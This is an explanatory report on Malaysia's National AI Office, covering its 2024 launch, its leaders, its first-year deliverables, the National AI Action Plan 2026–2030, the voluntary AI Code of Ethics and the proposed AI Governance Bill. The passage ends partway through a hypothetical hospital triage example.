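# Malaysia's National AI Office: its launch, its leaders and its plans

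## How the office was founded and what it was asked to do, 2024

The National AI Office (NAIO) was the Malaysian government's coordinating office for artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched it on 12 December 2024 under the Ministry of Digital. On 28 July 2026 the government turned it into a permanent company and renamed it AI Malaysia, whose *FAQ* describes NAIO as an "incubation office" that laid the foundations. Most of Malaysia's current AI policy came through NAIO: the five-year National AI Action Plan 2026–2030, a voluntary code of ethics, and the proposed AI Governance Bill, which would be the country's first AI law to cover every sector. The office started with RM10 million (about US$2.3 million), relied on outside administrative support and had no legal powers.

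### The ministries and the earlier plans

The Ministry of Digital, under minister Gobind Singh Deo, was one year old on the day NAIO was launched, according to Twentytwo13's *PM launches National AI Office*. It already had an agency for keeping large national plans on track, MyDIGITAL Corporation, which dates from September 2021. MyDIGITAL Corporation's *About Us* describes the duties of a programme office, with no licensing or enforcement among them. The agency's staff monitor progress on two older strategies, the Malaysia Digital Economy Blueprint and the National Fourth Industrial Revolution Policy, sort out problems with federal and state bodies, and encourage partnerships with business.

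AI policy, however, had been the responsibility of another ministry, the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI). Its main plan was the *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025 (AI-Rmap)* (2021). The document carries a 2021 copyright, but according to Bernama's *MOSTI launches five Technology Roadmaps* (2022), the science minister launched it along with four other technology roadmaps on 9 August 2022, when nearly a third of its five years had passed.

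The roadmap's six strategies covered governance, research and development, digital infrastructure, talent, public awareness and adoption, and a national "innovation ecosystem" joining government, universities, industry and society. It also reported a 2021 survey of 173 organisations, in which 58.2% said they had no suitable regulations and ethical frameworks for AI in place, and 9.9% said theirs were complete.

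In the roadmap, MOSTI proposed an AI Coordination and Implementation Unit that resembled NAIO. It was to be the "apex government body on all matters related to AI", arbitrating all AI issues in Malaysia and answering directly to the science minister. Its first task would have been to set up a committee to scan for emerging technologies and advise on policy. MOSTI set up a National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee to coordinate and monitor the roadmap, according to the International Science Council (2025). NAIO later took on much of the role MOSTI had designed for the unit, but under a different minister and without the power to arbitrate.

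In October 2024 a deputy science minister, Mohammad Yusof Apdal, said the roadmap was 63% complete as of the third quarter, according to Media Selangor's *Malaysia’s AI Roadmap 2021-2025 achieves 63 pct completion milestone by third quarter* (2024). He also spoke of AI producing a 30% increase in estimates of gross domestic product. This figure refers to a faster rate of growth, not an economy 30% larger. The roadmap takes a baseline growth rate of 4.4% a year and adds 1.2 percentage points for AI, which makes growth about 27% faster, and MOSTI rounded this to 30%.

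MOSTI's other large product was a set of ethical guidelines, which Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof launched on 20 September 2024. MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics*, or AIGE for short, rest on seven principles:

- fairness
- reliability, safety and control
- privacy and security
- inclusiveness
- transparency
- accountability
- the pursuit of human benefit and happiness

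In its launch release, MOSTI (2024) named three audiences: members of the public who use AI, policymakers, and AI developers and suppliers. It also invited industries to write their own, more specific rules.

Compliance with the guidelines was voluntary. The science minister, Chang Lih Kang, told reporters that existing laws were adequate for now and that companies should treat the guidelines as a discipline to follow. He hoped parts of them would eventually become law, according to The Star's *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players* (2024). In the autumn of 2024, Malaysia had no AI law, and its roadmap had a year left to run. Chang announced at the launch of the guidelines, which Gobind also attended, that the government would open an AI office in November.

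### From Cabinet approval to launch

The Cabinet had already agreed to the office by then, on 28 August 2024 according to the launch release (National AI Office, 2024). Gobind announced the decision on 5 September, in remarks carried by Bernama, the national news agency. He said the Cabinet had met "two weeks ago", although 28 August was only eight days earlier. He argued for the office mostly on economic grounds that day, saying it would help make Malaysia a regional AI hub and persuade investors from around the world to see the country as a place for data centres.

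The ministry advertised the senior posts on 30 September and closed applications on 11 October. The Ministry of Digital's *National AI Office to Shape Future of AI in Malaysia* (2024) lists openings for a chief executive and two directors, one for an "AI Policy Lab" and one for an "AI Innovation Exchange". Law (2024), in *Malaysian Government Now Looking To Fill Positions For NAIO*, reported vacancies below them for two managers and two executives, bringing the total to seven. The directors' titles show that the office was meant to have one side for rules and policy and another for work with industry.

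Anwar's Budget 2025, tabled in October, allocated RM10 million to establish the office. In *Budget 2025 Accelerates Malaysia’s Transformation in AI* (2024), MyDIGITAL Corporation welcomed the sum, along with funds for a proposed ASEAN AI Safety Network, through which Southeast Asian states would cooperate on AI safety. MyDIGITAL was also to lead that proposal. By comparison, the government approved RM71.1 billion of investment in information and communications in 2024, according to its investment authority, cited in The Star's *Malaysia launches national AI office for policy, regulation* (2024).

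The launch slipped from November to December, and some basic questions were still open. On 11 November a member of parliament, Abdul Khalib Abdullah, asked what the government would do about the harmful effects of AI, including leaks of personal data. Gobind replied that NAIO would study whether Malaysia needed to change its laws or write new ones, and would monitor how each sector used AI, according to Bernama's *NAIO to Study Laws to Combat Future Technology Challenges* (2024). On 28 November, two weeks before the launch, he told the same chamber that the ministry would review the office's structure. Bernama's *Digital Ministry To Review Structure Of National AI Office* (2024) reported that he also said research was still needed to highlight why the office was important. That order is odd, but it fits the government's decision to open the office first and settle its form later.

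Anwar launched NAIO on 12 December at a trade and exhibition centre in Kuala Lumpur. In his speech, the prime minister said he hoped the office would help Malaysia "conceptualise, plan, research, coordinate, and implement". He also wanted Malaysian developers to write software so that the resulting data would not reflect only Western, Eastern or other foreign perspectives. Gobind gave examples of AI that helps fishermen find the best spots, farmers raise their yields and local authorities prepare for natural disasters. The government also announced partnerships with six companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three had all announced data centre, cloud or AI projects in Malaysia within the previous year, and any AI law that NAIO helped to write would have to deal with businesses like theirs.

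### The mandate

According to the launch release, which gives the mandate in broad terms, the National AI Office was to foster innovation, advance collaboration across sectors, and bring AI into government, industry and society. It would also lead efforts in AI research, adoption and commercialisation, and improve policy frameworks with attention to security and ethics. These tasks, and those that ministers and officials had described that autumn, can be grouped into four kinds of work.

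The office was to write national plans, above all the successor to MOSTI's roadmap, and advise the government on what to do next. It was also to get ministries, agencies, companies and universities to work to the same plan. The Ministry of Digital had called the office the "central authority" for Malaysia's AI agenda, and Adrian Marcellus, the chief executive of MyDIGITAL, used the same words after the budget. By this they meant that it would be a focal point, without the power to give orders.

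Promoting adoption was the most prominent of the four. It covered attracting investment, encouraging companies and public agencies to use AI, and building skills. The office's slogan, in its *About NAIO*, was that it would turn Malaysia from a consumer of AI into a producer.

NAIO's regulatory role is the least clear part of its work. News reports at the time, drawing on the office's website, mentioned "regulatory oversight". The launch release does not mention regulation and instead uses the terms "governance", "policy frameworks" and "ethics". Gobind had promised Parliament a study of the law and some monitoring, which more accurately describes what NAIO could do in 2024. It could propose rules, but it had none to enforce. From the start, it was also responsible for both promoting AI for the government and drafting the government's AI rules, two jobs that can conflict.

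### Seven deliverables in twelve months

In October the ministry named three results it wanted within 12 months: the action plan, a regulatory framework and faster adoption in key sectors. By the launch there were seven, also due within 12 months, according to *National AI Office officially opens its doors* (Chapree, 2024). Counting from the launch, the deadline was December 2025. The names below are official, and the purposes follow the short descriptions on the office's website.

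| Deliverable | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| AI Technology Action Plan 2026–2030 | A strategic roadmap to make Malaysia more competitive and give foreign investors confidence |
| AI Adoption Regulatory Framework | Rules to promote ethical and sustainable adoption of AI |
| Acceleration of AI Technology Adaptation | Wider use of AI in Malaysia's main sectors |
| AI Code of Ethics | Responsible and ethical use of AI throughout the management value chain |
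| AI Impact Study for Government | An assessment of the effects of AI in government |
| National AI Trend Report | A market overview of how mature AI is in selected sectors |
| Datasets related to AI technology | Data for designing initiatives for particular groups |

Some of these promises are easier to check than others. Anyone can check whether a code of ethics or a trend report exists, but "Acceleration of AI Technology Adaptation" has no natural end, and its description gives no number to judge it by. The regulatory framework's stated purpose was to promote adoption, so the office presented regulation largely as a way to get more people to use AI with confidence. The office did not say whether the framework would be a law, and the government moved to an AI Governance Bill only later.

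Not all of this work was new. NAIO had one year to produce an AI code of ethics, which MOSTI had already planned in its roadmap, with work spread over four years from 2021 to 2025, according to the Asia Society. The guidelines of September 2024 also contained a section on a code of ethics for developers and suppliers.

The office also had tasks that were not on the list. Its head, Shamsul Izhan Abdul Majid, usually known as Sam Majid, said it would look into an AI "sandbox", a controlled setting where organisations can test new systems, and work with existing schemes for this. It would also help shape a national strategy on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

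### Incubation, and the limits on the office

For its first 12 months, the government would "incubate" NAIO inside MyDIGITAL instead of setting it up as a stand-alone agency. MyDIGITAL handled the administration so that the new staff could start work at once. At the launch, Marcellus said the office's future form would also be decided during this period. It might become an independent agency, or even a statutory body (one created by an Act of Parliament) with power to regulate.

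In December 2024, NAIO was based on a Cabinet decision, not a statute. It could not license an AI system, demand documents from a company or fine anyone. Before the launch, Majid told journalists that NAIO was not the gatekeeper of AI in Malaysia. Chapree added that this was true at least for the time being, which was a sensible qualification given what Marcellus had said about the options.

Incubating NAIO inside MyDIGITAL let it start work without waiting for the legislation a statutory body requires, and the government wanted an action plan ready for 2026. But NAIO had no formal standing over the ministries it had to coordinate, including MOSTI, whose roadmap was still in force. Incubation also lasted longer than planned. Bernama's *NAIO Set To Be Officially Institutionalised On July 28* (2026) reported that the office was still inside MyDIGITAL in June 2026, a year and a half after the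 launch, and that Gobind said permanent status would give it the authority to oversee and coordinate AI affairs.

### The first leaders

Majid came to NAIO from the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, the country's communications regulator, where he was chief technology and innovation officer. He had earlier worked for the expressway operator PLUS Malaysia and the technology company TERAS Teknologi, according to Fintech News Malaysia's *PM Anwar Ibrahim Officially Launches National AI Office in Malaysia* (2024). He also has a research master's degree in engineering from the University of Melbourne and has founded start-ups, according to Smart Cities Asia's *Shamsul Izhan Abdul Majid*. Whyte's *Malaysia wants to crack the world's top 10 AI nations by 2030*, based on an interview with Majid, describes the head of NAIO in 2024 as a "one-man band" with seven tasks to finish in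 a year.

Marcellus, whose agency housed the office, trained as an electrical engineer and has a degree from the University of Mississippi. Marcellus has worked for more than two decades on business integration and large transformation projects across the Asia-Pacific region, and also heads Malaysia's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which MyDIGITAL hosts with the World Economic Forum. Majid was responsible for producing the seven deliverables, while Marcellus ran the host organisation and had a say in the office's eventual form.

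Gobind was the minister responsible for NAIO. He announced the Cabinet's approval, defended the office in Parliament and set out its purposes at the launch. He also chairs the board of MyDIGITAL Corporation, the company that housed the office.

Sources disagree about Majid's title. GovInsider's *Malaysia aims to be a global leader in responsible AI innovation* and conference biographies call Majid "CEO", probably because the ministry had advertised for a chief executive. Reports from the launch say that Majid was to "head" the office or was its "Head". "Head" is the safer title because the office also uses it. A notice in the draft of its *National AI Action Plan 2030* (2025) requires permission from the "Head, National AI Office" to reproduce the text.

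## The action plan, the code of ethics and the other first-year promises, 2025–2026

When NAIO's first twelve months ended in December 2025, the action plan was still a draft and the code of ethics was unfinished. Both came out in July 2026, about seven months late. The regulatory framework became the AI Governance Bill. There do not seem to be separate publications for the other four promises, although the action plan includes adoption and datasets.

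| Promise (all due December 2025) | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Technology Action Plan 2026–2030 | Out since 28 July 2026 as the National AI Action Plan 2026–2030; full text public in English and Malay |
| AI Code of Ethics | Out since July 2026 as a voluntary code; text available in both languages through an online form |
| Acceleration of AI Technology Adaptation | Now part of the action plan; no separate adoption roadmap found |
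| AI Impact Study for Government | No published study found |
| National AI Trend Report | No published report found |
| Datasets related to AI technology | Plans for a National Data Bank; no published NAIO datasets found |

### Drafting the action plan

The National AI Action Plan is the new name for the "AI Technology Action Plan" announced at the launch. The government listed a "National AI Action Plan 2030" among NAIO's seven deliverables in its economic outlook, according to TechNode Global.

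Officials gave conflicting accounts of how far along the action plan was. On 23 June 2025 Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof said the plan, still under its older name, was in the final stages of preparation, according to The Vibes' *Malaysia finalises National AI Technology Action Plan to align ethics and innovation* (2025). Eight days later the government opened a public consultation, which it called "an initial step in developing" the same plan. The plan then took another 13 months.

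The consultation was a short questionnaire on NAIO's website and social media accounts, and it surveyed opinion more than it consulted people on proposals. The Ministry of Digital said in *NAIO Invites Public Input For National AI Action Plan* (2025) that it wanted to know whether people thought Malaysia was ready for AI, what worried them (it suggested job losses and data privacy) and which national problems AI might help with. It also asked for "bold or imaginative ideas".

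NAIO also brought in outside experts through seven working groups. Their members come from technology, universities, industry, government agencies and civil society, according to AI Malaysia's *Read the Full National AI Action Plan 2026 - 2030*. According to an update to Werner (2024), *Malaysia Establishes National AI Office to Drive Regional Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the groups were in place by September 2025 and were meant to shape policy with a focus on ethics and sustainability.

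In October 2025 Gobind expected to table the plan that December. He said it would expand on MOSTI's ethical guidelines, as Mohd Shaharuddin (2025) reported in *National Artificial Intelligence Action Plan 2026-2030 To Be Tabled In December*. NAIO circulated a draft with a second survey, which closed on 30 November. That left the office at most a month to read the replies, revise the text and get it to ministers, and it missed the deadline. In February 2026 Gobind said implementation would begin that year, according to The Sun Daily's *Malaysia enters critical phase of AI nation push* (2026), but in mid-March his ministry was still finalising the document.

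The government unveiled the plan on 28 July 2026, at the launch of AI Malaysia. MOSTI's roadmap had expired at the end of 2025, so Malaysia went almost seven months without a current national AI plan. The official fact sheet has no date for Cabinet approval.

### The 28 initiatives

The plan has 28 initiatives. Fourteen are sectoral drivers, officially called "Impact Engines", each of which aims to change how one part of the economy or public life works. The other 14 are foundational enablers, which supply what all the sectors need. AI Malaysia's *National AI Action Plan 2026 - 2030 Fact Sheet* lists healthcare, cities, public services, manufacturing and financial services among the sectors. The enablers include talent, research, data, computing power and governance.

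NAIO said it chose the sectors in its 2025 draft, the *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan 2030*, by looking for economic and social benefits. For economic benefit, it picked established industries, which already contribute a lot to gross domestic product (GDP) and are organised well enough to spread AI quickly, and emerging industries that the government had already made a priority. For social benefit, it picked fields that serve many citizens, such as food security, education and the environment.

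The enablers fall under five headings: talent, policy, infrastructure, digital trust and investment. Anwar had announced a five-pillar "AI Nation" framework at the ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit in 2025 and put the Ministry of Digital in charge of it, with NAIO in support, according to The Sun's *PM Anwar unveils five pillars for Malaysia's AI nation framework*. The final plan kept the headings, but "policy" unusually covers getting research out of universities and into use, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*, while rules and safeguards come under "digital trust".

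The most concrete part of the draft is a set of six "catalytic" initiatives, which NAIO wanted to show results within 18 months. Three were for particular sectors:

- In healthcare, hospitals would use AI in diagnosis, and the work would produce a basic medical dataset for care and research. NAIO wanted this to grow into a national clinical dataset covering fields such as radiology and pathology.
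- Selected cities would get a roadmap for an "AI stack", meaning a shared set of AI systems. The government would then build the stack, connect it to a national command system and extend it to other cities.
- Citizens would be able to use some of the digital services on MyGov, the government's services platform, through an AI interface. Later versions would offer personalised services, using the national digital identity scheme, MyDigital ID.

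The other three were enablers. NAIO proposed a worldwide search for AI talent, "AI Growth Zones" and a governance framework that would include an AI law. It marked the draft as subject to revision, so in late 2025 these were intentions rather than firm commitments.

The draft also gives NAIO's reasons for wanting a new plan. NAIO warned that Malaysia could lose skilled workers and foreign investment to neighbouring countries, which were spending more on talent and computing power. It also cited job disruption and artificial general intelligence (usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work), which it expected to bring "disruptive autonomy" in decision-making. Still, five of the six catalytic initiatives aim to increase the use of AI or attract people and investment, and only the governance framework is mainly about controlling AI.

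At least one of the final plan's initiatives, E14 ("AI-Aware Stewardship"), has already led to a publication. The *Boardroom Primer*, released in July 2026, is a voluntary guide for directors and senior managers who oversee their companies' use of AI. According to the OECD, which keeps a database of national AI policies, it covers how to assess and manage AI risks and how boards can judge their own readiness. At the July launch, Anwar also offered three months of free access to premium AI tools to young people who complete the government's AI literacy course, AI Untuk Rakyat ("AI for the People"), with a target of 100,000 young people.

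### What "AI Nation by 2030" means

The aspiration comes from the Thirteenth Malaysia Plan, the government's general development plan. The definition that the National AI Office quoted from it is a country with AI "integrated holistically as the main thrust" in its economic development, administration and daily life. Nobody could test that. The measurable content is in three targets on the fact sheet:

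- 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points of extra GDP growth a year, or roughly RM13 billion to RM20 billion annually
- 300,000 to 500,000 new AI-related jobs
- a place in the global top 10 for AI readiness by 2030, with the top 20 as a marker for 2028

MOSTI's roadmap had also assumed that AI would add 1.2 percentage points to growth, which is now the top of the target range. The ringgit figures fit an economy of about RM1.65 trillion and seem to be the gain from a single year. If Malaysia achieved such gains five years running and they lasted, the economy would end up at least RM65 billion to RM100 billion larger than it would otherwise have been. That is a large effect, but it would be hard to verify because statisticians would need a model to estimate how fast the economy would have grown without AI.

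The jobs target may overlap with that of Malaysia Digital 2030, a broader plan for the digital economy that the government launched a month before the AI plan came out. The broader plan promises 500,000 new high-value jobs over the same period, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Digital 2030 Launched* (2026). A new machine-learning engineer could count towards both totals. The fact sheet does not define an "AI-related" job or explain how the two figures fit together.

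The ranking would be the easiest target to check, but the fact sheet doesn't name the index. In July 2025 Gobind cited two indexes as baselines, according to The Star's *Malaysia sets sights on regional AI leadership with 2026-2030 action plan* (2025). Malaysia ranked 24th of 193 countries in the Government AI Readiness Index, compiled by the consultancy Oxford Insights, and 26th of 36 in Stanford University's AI Index. The phrase "AI readiness" suggests that the government means the Oxford Insights index.

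The government also raised this target while the plan was late. In December 2025 the target was still the top 20 by 2030, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Malaysia Accelerates National AI Agenda* (2025). By July 2026 the government wanted to reach the top 20 by 2028 and the top 10 by 2030.

None of the three targets measures how many companies, public agencies or citizens use AI, even though wide use is central to the Thirteenth Malaysia Plan's definition of an AI nation. Malaysia could therefore climb the rankings without meeting that definition, or meet it without climbing the rankings.

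The fact sheet has no budget for the plan either. The 2026 Budget gave NAIO RM18.1 million, out of RM1.36 billion for the Ministry of Digital, according to Newswav's *Malaysia targets AI nation status by 2030*. That is nearly double the office's first allocation, but it would not pay for 28 national programmes. The same Budget set aside RM2 billion, about 110 times NAIO's allocation, for a "sovereign" AI cloud (computing capacity under national control), according to the consultancy KPMG. Most of the money for the initiatives will have to come from other ministries and private investors, so AI Malaysia will have to coordinate spending it does not control.

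### The AI Code of Ethics

The code, or AICE, is a voluntary guide for organisations in any sector that design, develop or deploy AI. It adopts the seven principles of MOSTI's 2024 guidelines, from fairness to the pursuit of human benefit. AI Malaysia's *Voluntary Artificial Intelligence (AI) Code Of Ethics (AICE)* describes the code as an "operational bridge" between those principles and the work of building and running AI systems. The code also allows for principles that the government or individual sectors may adopt later.

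The two documents are easy to confuse. On the day he launched MOSTI's guidelines, Fadillah also called them a code of ethics, according to The Star's *Govt to launch AI code of ethics, says Fadillah* (2024). MOSTI's guidelines describe what responsible AI should be like and are written for the general public, policymakers and the AI industry. The AICE sets out what organisations should do at each stage of an AI system's life, from the first design to retirement.

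What fairness requires depends on the stage of development. According to AI Malaysia's *Practical Guide*, an older guide on the office's website, fairness during data collection means checking that the data represent the people concerned and are free of biases that could lead to discrimination. When a team builds the model, it means choosing algorithms that do not carry existing biases forward. A developer given only the word "fairness" has to work out these steps alone. The guide also describes verification and validation, the checks before a system goes into use, as the stage that organisations often overlook.

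This guide already applied the seven principles stage by stage, so the AICE continued existing work. It was also behind the schedule in MOSTI's roadmap, which ran to 2025 and set aside its first two years for studying codes from other countries and international organisations, according to the Asia Society.

Neither document has legal force, so AI Malaysia cannot penalise a company that ignores the AICE. The code can help organisations that want to behave well but do not know how. For the rest, Malaysia has to rely on existing laws, such as those on personal data and cybersecurity, until Parliament passes an AI law.

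### Adoption, the two studies and the datasets

NAIO worked on AI adoption from the start. In March 2025, the Ministry of Digital said in a statement marking the office's first 100 days that AI was already improving public services, helping healthcare providers with diagnosis and adding value for farmers. NAIO had formed partnerships to spread AI in agriculture and other sectors, according to The Star's *NAIO marks first 100 days in driving Malaysia's AI transformation* (2025). Werner also mentions smart cameras in Kuala Lumpur and the rollout of Google's Gemini tools to 445,000 government officers.

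It is hard to tell how much of this was due to NAIO. Google and other companies were already selling AI in Malaysia, and other agencies had their own programmes. For example, the National Digital Department published the 2025 guidelines on how public bodies should adopt AI, which AI Malaysia lists on its *Governance* page. The plan's sectoral drivers now cover what a separate adoption roadmap would have covered.

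Of the first-year promises, the impact study and the trend report have the least public evidence of progress. Neither is on AI Malaysia's governance page or among the recent titles in MyDIGITAL's *Publications*, which include the Malaysia Digital 2030 plan and a 2025 progress report on the two older digital strategies. NAIO may have written the impact study for internal use, since its subject was the government. If so, the public cannot see what effect AI was having in government before the action plan began, and will find it harder to judge whether the plan delivers the more efficient civil service it promises.

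By October 2025, the government was planning a National Data Bank, according to Scoop's *National AI Action Plan 2026-2030 to be unveiled in December* (2025). This plan and the clinical dataset in the draft action plan spread the work on datasets over several years. That is more realistic than the original deadline, because hospitals and ministries hold much of the useful data and NAIO had no power to make them share it.

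### MY-AI Standards and the ASEAN AI Safety Network

Two other projects were not among the seven promises. One is MY-AI Standards, an online platform that Gobind launched on 10 March 2026, where organisations can find more than 80 international technical standards for AI. According to KPMG, the national cybersecurity agency, CyberSecurity Malaysia, built it with support from NAIO, the Department of Standards Malaysia and SIRIM, a government-owned standards and testing company. AI Malaysia now runs the platform. The government gave itself 12 months, until March 2027, to show progress.

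KPMG places the platform in the first of three phases: standards, then regulation, then legislation. But the phases overlap, because the government was already drafting its AI bill when the platform opened.

The Ministry of Digital said in *My-AI Standards To Anchor Trusted AI Development And Address Deepfake Risk* (2026) that the standards would help reduce deepfakes and scams by building transparency and traceability into AI systems. This can work only for systems whose makers follow the standards. Fraudsters can choose tools that leave no trace, so the platform will probably help companies that want to show customers their systems are sound more than it helps victims of fraud.

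The ASEAN AI Safety Network began as a proposal in Budget 2025. MyDIGITAL Corporation said the network would institutionalise the AI principles endorsed by Southeast Asia's digital ministers and support a regional roadmap for responsible AI from 2025 to 2030. Governments, businesses, academics and civil society groups would use it to share good practice within ASEAN and with its outside partners. These functions would make it more like a forum than a regulator or a testing laboratory.

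Malaysia chaired ASEAN in 2025 and made the ASEAN AI Safety Network one of its priority economic projects that year. In MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, released on 28 October 2025, Gobind called it a platform for turning "shared principles into concrete action". Its base was less settled, as MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia and WEF Drive ASEAN's Next Leap in AI Governance*, published the same day, describes the network only as "envisioned to be anchored in Kuala Lumpur".

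## The AI Governance Bill, 2025–2026

The regulatory framework that NAIO promised at its launch became the AI Governance Bill. By early December 2026 the government had not put the Bill before Parliament, and it does not seem to have published a draft. Evidence of the Bill's likely contents comes from a July 2026 consultation paper and ministers' statements, which do not always agree.

### The timetable

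Gobind told Parliament on 24 November 2025 that the drafting of the Bill was nearly complete, according to The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind*. The Bill was part of a larger legal framework that was due to go to the Cabinet in June 2026, according to *Malaysia to Introduce Comprehensive Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* by AMCHAM Malaysia, the American business chamber.

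Two later statements make "nearly complete" hard to take literally. Malay Mail's *Deputy minister* (2026) reports that on 20 January 2026 the deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, said research was still under way on how the law should treat intent and legal capacity. Twentytwo13's *Existing Copyright Act to be enforced alongside new AI Governance Bill* quotes Anwar as telling Parliament on 24 February that the Bill was "still at an early stage of drafting at the ministerial level".

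MyDIGITAL Corporation then sought a contractor, with registration due by 27 March and proposals by 14 April. Its *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill* requires the contractor to review Malaysia's existing laws for gaps, compare the laws of other countries, help the ministry prepare the draft, and plan the consultation. Because governments usually look for gaps in the law before writing a bill to fill them, the ministry probably had a policy outline in November 2025, or an early text that it later reopened.

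The government does not seem to have explained the difference. It came closest in February, when Anwar said that the law was a new approach for Malaysia and most other countries, and that the government wanted to look at anything it might have overlooked. He also promised that a parliamentary select committee would examine the Bill.

NAIO held its public consultation from 10 to 31 July. It was still asking basic questions, such as how to define AI and which uses to exempt. On 23 July Access Partnership, a consultancy that sells advice on the Bill, described it as "still pre-drafting" in *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026). The consultancy expected government lawyers to formally draft the Bill between August and October, and Parliament to receive it in November or December.

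Gobind's own dates also changed. In February he expected to submit the Bill to Parliament in 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up legal framework for AI governance*. On 10 September he said it would be tabled that quarter, or in the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). By 5 October he was giving the date as early 2027. NAIO originally promised the framework for December 2025, so it will be more than a year late even if Gobind meets this date.

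### What the Bill would cover

The two fullest accounts of the consultation paper come from law firms, Baker McKenzie and Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), both of which advise companies that would have to comply. The Bill would apply to an AI system that meets any one of three tests:

- someone puts it on the market or into service in Malaysia
- someone designs, develops or uses it in Malaysia
- a Deployer established in Malaysia uses it, wherever the servers are

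The Bill would cover an AI system's "lifecycle", from early development until its owner withdraws it. On the day the consultation opened, Gobind said the Bill would govern AI systems and leave AI-generated content to existing laws, according to MLex's *Malaysia launches consultation on AI governance bill* (2026). Less than three weeks earlier, he had presented it as a way to curb deepfakes, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). The two statements are compatible if the Bill sets duties for whoever makes or runs a deepfake tool and other laws cover the person who posts the video.

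The Bill would regulate Developers and Deployers. A Developer is anyone who materially shapes what a system can do, how well it works, what limits it has or what risks it creates. This includes companies that train a model, as well as those that adapt it, build it into a larger system or modify it later. A Deployer decides whether, where and how to use the system in the real world. A bank that buys a model, retrains it on its own records and uses it to assess loans would be both.

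The bill exempts individuals who use AI for personal, family or household purposes, and systems used solely for national defence or security. A surveillance system that serves both the army and a shopping centre would therefore not qualify. It is less clear whether ordinary police work would count as security.

### Five principles and "due regard"

Developers and Deployers would have to follow five principles:

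- human dignity, which includes keeping important decisions open to human review
- transparency and explainability
- accountability, so that responsibility always rests with an identifiable person and never with the AI system
- safety and security, with precautions taken before a risk materialises
- responsible data governance

The list differs from the seven principles in MOSTI's guidelines and the AI Code of Ethics. Fairness and inclusiveness are no longer separate principles, and in Baker McKenzie's account fairness comes up only as something that depends on good data. A company that has built its procedures around the voluntary code would have to recheck them.

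The legal duty is to have "due regard" to the principles, which means applying them actively and in proportion to the system's nature, context and possible impact. But in January, Wilson had promised a statutory "duty of care", which normally requires reasonable steps to avoid harming others and often lets people sue if a breach harms them. "Due regard" sounds weaker, since a company could take the principles seriously, document this, and still cause harm. The ministry does not seem to have said whether it dropped the duty of care or plans to word it differently.

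### Harms and risk tiers

The paper defines risk as the possibility that an AI system will cause harm, and names four harms: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Federal Constitution, and contravention of any written law. Rahmat Lim & Partners describe the four as a baseline, so the government could add others. The level of risk would depend on how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, how long it would last, and whether it could be undone. That level places the system in one of three tiers.

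| Tier | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable risk | Someone develops or deploys the system with intent to cause harm | Outright ban |
| 2. High risk | No intent to cause harm, but the system creates a risk of it | Risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
| 3. Low risk | No foreseeable material harm | Due regard to the principles, good practice and lighter compliance |

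In October, Gobind said high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). Baker McKenzie had not included testing in its July list of high-risk obligations.

### Incident reports and the sandbox

Developers and Deployers would have to report AI incidents. An incident is any failure, weakness, misuse or unexpected effect of an AI system that causes or could cause harm. A report would cover the nature of the incident, the foreseeable harm, what the organisation did to contain it, the root cause if known, and the repairs. Members of the public could also complain directly. This resembles incident reporting in aviation, where investigators also learn from near misses, and it would give the government a national record of AI failures.

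The Bill would also create an AI sandbox. Majid had said in 2024 that NAIO would look into one. Companies testing systems in the sandbox would not have to meet all the rules at once. The government could run one central sandbox or let sector regulators run several. Baker McKenzie expect sandboxes to help smaller companies most, since they often lack the staff to deal with complicated rules. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the MP Rodziah Ismail asked in Parliament in February for rules that would not overburden small firms. Anwar replied that the Bill would include a risk classification framework.

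### The Central AI Authority

A new Central AI Authority would run the scheme and have three functions. Its safety work would include updating the risk framework, supervising assessments, supporting tests and cooperating with other countries. Its investigators would establish what happened in an incident and who was involved, and the Authority could issue directions to reduce the risk. Its third function, "enablement", would involve writing guidance, training public bodies and overseeing the sandboxes.

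Existing regulators could become "Sectoral Leads" and take on some of these powers, provided they have enough legal authority, expertise and capacity. They would turn the national rules into guidelines or codes of practice for their industries. The central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, is an obvious candidate because it was already collecting comments on AI in finance in 2025, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. Six months before the consultation, the cybersecurity expert Fong Choong Fook had proposed nearly the same division of labour in The Star's *AI Bill to iron out usage* (2026), with a central authority setting standards and sector regulators enforcing them.

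The government has not said publicly that AI Malaysia will become the Authority, and neither law firm reports that the paper names any body for the role. In October Gobind described AI Malaysia as a source of specialist expertise for measuring the effects and risks of AI, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. AI Malaysia is a company, so Parliament would have to give it legal powers before it could investigate anyone. If it became the regulator, it would both promote AI to Malaysian businesses and regulate them. A separate Authority would reduce this conflict but not remove it, because enablement and enforcement would still be combined.

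Penalties are just as unsettled. Neither firm mentions fines or prison terms. Earlier in the year Gobind had promised mechanisms to deal with negligence and misuse, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Legal and Regulatory Developments on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance in Malaysia* (2026), so penalties may appear in the Bill. If a company can ignore a direction or keep an incident quiet without penalty, the mandatory duties will work much like the voluntary code Malaysia already has.

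### An example from a hospital

Suppose a hospital in Kuala Lumpur uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency. A foreign company built the system and runs it on servers abroad. The system gives low priority to a man having a heart attack. A nurse notices and moves him to the front of the queue, and he recovers.

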